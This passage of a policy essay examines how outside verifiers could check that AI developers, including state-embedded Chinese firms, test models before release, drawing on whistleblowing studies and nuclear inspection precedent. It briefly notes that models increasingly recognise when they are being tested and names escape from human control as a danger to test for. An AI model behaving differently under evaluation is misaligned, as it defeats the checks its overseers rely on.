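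Scher also suggests regular written statements from five or more employees in different departments, each confirming that the company is following the rules. In an ordinary company, it is harder to get five people to sign a false statement than one. The extra signatures add much less assurance if the same party secretary can pressure all five employees.

### Model evaluations

A verifier can also test the model directly. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the company supplied the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and designing tests that measure something useful. To protect secrets, they suggest running the test in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Basic versions should be available soon, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government.

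The verifier would then need to know that the public is using the tested model. If a company fixes the settings that introduce randomness, a model should give the same output to the same input every time. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to this and find a fairly simple remedy for each. A verifier could send identical questions to the tested model and the public service and compare the answers.

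The tests themselves are the weakest part. Scher warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and concludes that a result can justify further investigation but cannot settle whether a company has complied. Still, evaluation hardly depends on employees, and where a developer publishes its weights, evaluation does not depend on the company or its government either. Outsiders can therefore examine the models that DeepSeek or Moonshot releases openly much more thoroughly than an American model that runs only on its developer's servers. But even a perfect evaluation would not show what the managers knew when they released the model.

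### Interviews and whistleblowing

Employees can best describe managers' knowledge and motives. Scher considers interviews and whistleblower programmes straightforward to set up, and neither requires new technology. A whistleblower reports a breach deliberately, whereas an interviewee may reveal one by accident, for instance by giving a different test date from a colleague.

Both methods rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254 in Google's Gemini paper. Far fewer people may know that a company skipped a safety test, and that number could fall further as AI systems take over more of the research.

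The best evidence on whistleblowers in this field comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which examines 30 well-known cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects missing information), and four received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously, though famous cases probably understate how common anonymity is. The study recommends financial rewards, legal protection and anonymous channels.

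Each remedy is weaker when the state is involved in the company. American securities regulators pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty their information leads to, but breaking a voluntary promise brings no penalty from which to pay a reward. A law against retaliation protects employees only if the government will enforce it against the company. Anonymity helps less if only four people knew about the skipped test. The 30 cases cannot show how serious these problems are, because 73% were American and all involved people who spoke out.

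China's secrecy laws and party discipline could also silence much of a developer's staff at once. American employees who take part in their government's classified tests of hacking ability would likewise be unable to discuss the results with a Chinese or European inspector.

Baker and colleagues propose a partial solution. The company would regularly send all relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that anyone who reported something would not stand out. Employees could read what the company had declared about their work and say whether it was true. Both sides would agree in advance on the permitted questions. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular in-person meetings, because a government could block other ways of reaching the verifier.

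The arrangement does more to keep an employee from being identified than to reduce their fear. Baker and colleagues accept that a determined government might still succeed by choosing loyal staff and limiting what each of them knows. But the verifier would notice if the visits stopped. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and makes mistreating whistleblowers a violation, so a government that silenced one would break the agreement a second time.

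Better lie detectors would make interviews more informative, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused. A party committee could use them to look for disloyal employees.

### Observation from outside

Governments can learn some things without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, electricity use, customs records and large financial transactions as sources. These methods have long histories and work reasonably well for finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that, as dangerous models need fewer chips, the search for hidden computing capacity would fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

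In the sixth proposed layer, an intelligence agency intercepts messages or recruits an employee. This might reveal whether a company tested a model, which satellites cannot show. It does not need the company's cooperation, but the agency may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rivalry between the United States and China could still give third countries some reassurance, since each has a strong incentive to expose the other's violations.

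The table compares the methods for a promise to test a model before release.

| Method | Readiness | Need for staff to speak freely | Independent under the design rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre declarations | Ready | Low, except for finding omissions | Only if foreign records or inspectors confirm them |
| Security features in chips | Needs years of work | Low | Not if the inspected country controls the design |
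| Taps and sensors | Needs years of work | Low | Yes, if both sides build and check them |
| Inspections | Ready | Moderate | Yes for what inspectors see; for files, only with earlier fingerprints |
| Model evaluations | Partly ready | Low | Yes for published weights; otherwise needs proof of the right model |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Ready | Complete | Only if staff can speak without fear of the state |
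| Outside observation | Ready for large sites | Low, apart from human sources | Yes |

State embedding most weakens the verification methods that could reveal a company's decisions today, and the hardware that could compensate for employees not speaking up is mostly years away.

### When three sources fall silent together

Suppose a verifier has four sources, each with a 50% chance of revealing a violation. If the sources are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one reveals it.

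Now suppose that three of the four rely on company staff, whom the state silences together 60% of the time. In those cases only the fourth source can work, and the chance of detection is 50%. In the other 40% of cases, all four work as before:

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.94 ≈ 0.68

The total falls to about 68%, mostly because each staff source now works only 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). If the three staff sources were silenced independently, each 60% of the time, the total would be about 74%. The remaining six points are lost because the three fail together.

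More staff sources would barely help. A fourth would raise the total from about 68% to 69%, and even an unlimited number could not raise it above 70%. A second source that did not rely on staff would raise it to 84%. A verifier with money for one more project should therefore spend it on an independent measurement, even if another round of interviews would be cheaper.

A verifier who overestimates how independent its sources are will also be too reassured when none of them reports a violation. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has broken its promise. After no reports, that estimate should fall to about 1.5% if the detection rate is 94%, as assumed. With the true rate of 68%, it should fall only to about 7.5%, five times as high.

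The real figures are unknown, and assuming a fixed 60% is probably generous. A government has more reason to silence employees when there is something to hide, so staff sources would be most likely to fail when the verifier needed them.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with state-run operators for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories into weapons. A government often owns the facilities it reports on, so inspectors cannot treat the operator and the state as independent.

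The standard agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), deals with this by making the state responsible for all nuclear material in peaceful use under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns the facility. The state keeps accounts of its material, which the agency uses, but the agency must also make its own measurements. The IAEA compares the process to auditing a bank. An inspector checks a facility's books against the state's report and then verifies that the material is there.

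Most of the agency's information still comes from the states it inspects. The agency adds satellite images, sealed cameras, laboratory analysis, and dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. More than 275 inspectors carry out over 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. This practice is close to the design rule, because the agency starts with the state's declaration but never relies on it alone.

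The agency also grades its conclusions by how much it has confirmed. In 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it drew this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material. An AI verifier could use the same two grades. It could confirm that a company ran the tests it declared, or make the much stronger finding that the company has released no untested model.

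The analogy is seriously limited because the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, have never accepted the full safeguards that would serve as the model. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so each chooses which facilities to offer, and the agency selects some of them to inspect.

Nuclear inspectors can check whether material has gone missing because uranium has a weight and handling it leaves traces. A trained model is a file, and anyone with access can copy it without removing the original, so nothing goes missing. Chips are the closest substitute for uranium because they are physical and scarce, but inspectors cannot tell from counting them whether anyone tested a model. A safety promise is also harder to measure than a quantity of material, because it concerns whether managers did something and how well they did it.

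AI also changes faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the most advanced models, which leaves the other country less time to respond. A promise to test would not face this exact problem, but a list of dangerous capabilities agreed in one year might be out of date the next.

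### An ordered design

The following design borrows the nuclear arrangement for the narrower purpose of checking that companies test their most capable models before release and act on the results. It starts with the permissions the later steps need.

Governments should sign the verification agreement along with the companies, because a company cannot promise that its government will let inspectors in. Chinese law would also require a company to get official approval before handing over many of its records. The obligation should cover every developer under a government's jurisdiction whose models are above an agreed size, so that coverage does not depend on whether a 0.39% stake in DeepSeek makes it a state company. The United States would have to guarantee that accredited foreign evaluators keep their access if it issues another order like that of June 2026. Both sides would find a third-party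 inspectorate easier to trust than each other's officials, but it would take longer to create. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national office hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

Only a few promises should become state obligations. The best candidates are promises to run an agreed set of tests before release, keep dated records of them, hold back a model that fails until its developer has fixed the problem, and report serious incidents. The agreement should name the dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control, so that a test for politically sensitive answers does not count. The government should also promise not to instruct or pressure a company to skip a test, whether through a regulator, a state director or a party organisation. Promises to do research or attend conferences can stay voluntary.

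Each government would then declare the legal entities that train and release the models, the data centres they use, and who in each company can approve a release. The declaration should include anyone the state has placed in the company and any vetoes the state holds. For each model, the company would send the verifier fingerprints of the weights and the test results on the day of the test, and another fingerprint of the weights at release. If the weights changed in between, the verifier can ask whether the company repeated the tests.

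Next, the verifier would choose a random sample of the declared tests and rerun them on computers that both sides had secured, much as Beijing installed its own pollution monitors when it stopped relying on local officials. The verifier would also compare the tested model with the one the public uses. Power meters and network taps could be added once they are reliable, but the design should not be delayed until then.

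The verifier should choose whom to interview from a list of roles that includes testers, the managers who approve releases, data-centre staff, state directors and the party secretary. The regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose would work well for these interviews. Scher suggests that an employee's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but in an embedded company, having an official in the room would defeat the purpose of the interview. American audit inspectors have had to accept an official's presence in China. A lawyer whom the employee chooses, or an observer from a third country, would be a better safeguard. Because the state may silence staff anyway, the verifier should be able to reach its main findings without their testimony.

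Both sides will want to protect their models and methods. The nuclear agreement allows the IAEA to request only the information it needs, and lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them. An AI agreement could use the same two rules. Automated tests could report only whether a model passed, and people could see more detail if something looked wrong. AI auditors might eventually do some of this work, since the verifier could erase their memory afterwards.

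Access should be equal, with the same number of visits, the same notice period and the same list of roles in each country. The leading American companies would still have more to lose, because they keep their weights secret, while China's leading developers often publish theirs. Each side could reject an individual inspector, as states can under the nuclear agreement, but repeated rejections would count as a refusal.

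The agreement must also set a deadline and specify what happens after a refusal. A refusal may have an innocent explanation, but if it has no consequences, any company with something to hide will refuse. American export officers got more cooperation once delay had consequences. The nuclear agreement gives a state every reasonable chance to offer reassurance before the IAEA's board can report that the agency cannot verify compliance. Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of computers. For a missed safety test, a proportionate first step would be to list the model publicly as unverified and suspend the refusing country's own visits. Other governments could then decide whether to allow the model in public services.

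### The objection that no government would accept this

Questioning a party secretary, testing unreleased models and sending engineers to a foreign-controlled building every few months may be too intrusive for either country. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that governments may see inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such concerns out and assess only technical feasibility. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their own, much more ambitious treaty.

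Scher's 28 mechanisms also include secured offices where researchers cannot use personal phones, and software that monitors their work devices. The paper warns that governments could use tools like these for political repression. In an embedded company, they could give the state a detailed record of what engineers write and whom they talk to, which would make employees even less likely to speak. The design above leaves these tools out for that reason.

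In Gan's model, countries can sustain a pause only if neither loses more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from cooperating. Intrusion counts as a loss. A government that sees little danger in AI will therefore reject even light inspection, while one that has just had a serious incident might accept extensive inspection. Checking a promise to test is also less burdensome than policing a ban, because nobody has to search the country for hidden data centres.

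More modest arrangements are available in the meantime. Companies could keep standard records and show selected ones on request. Scher expects this to be easier to accept than resident auditors, though the evidence would be weaker. Evaluators from both countries could test the same published models and compare their results without entering any company. Each government could also offer one model for inspection, as nuclear-weapon states offer selected facilities. This would reveal little about the models it held back, but would give both sides practice in protecting secrets and settling disagreements. Baker and colleagues recommend such pilot projects, followed by serious attempts to defeat the equipment before anyone relies on it.

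The easiest step would be for the US-China dialogue to agree that, before each major release, a developer would send the other country's evaluators a fingerprint of its safety report. If the model later caused harm, investigators could ask for the report and check it against the fingerprint. The company could still refuse to produce the report, but neither it nor its government could rewrite the report to fit what had gone wrong.
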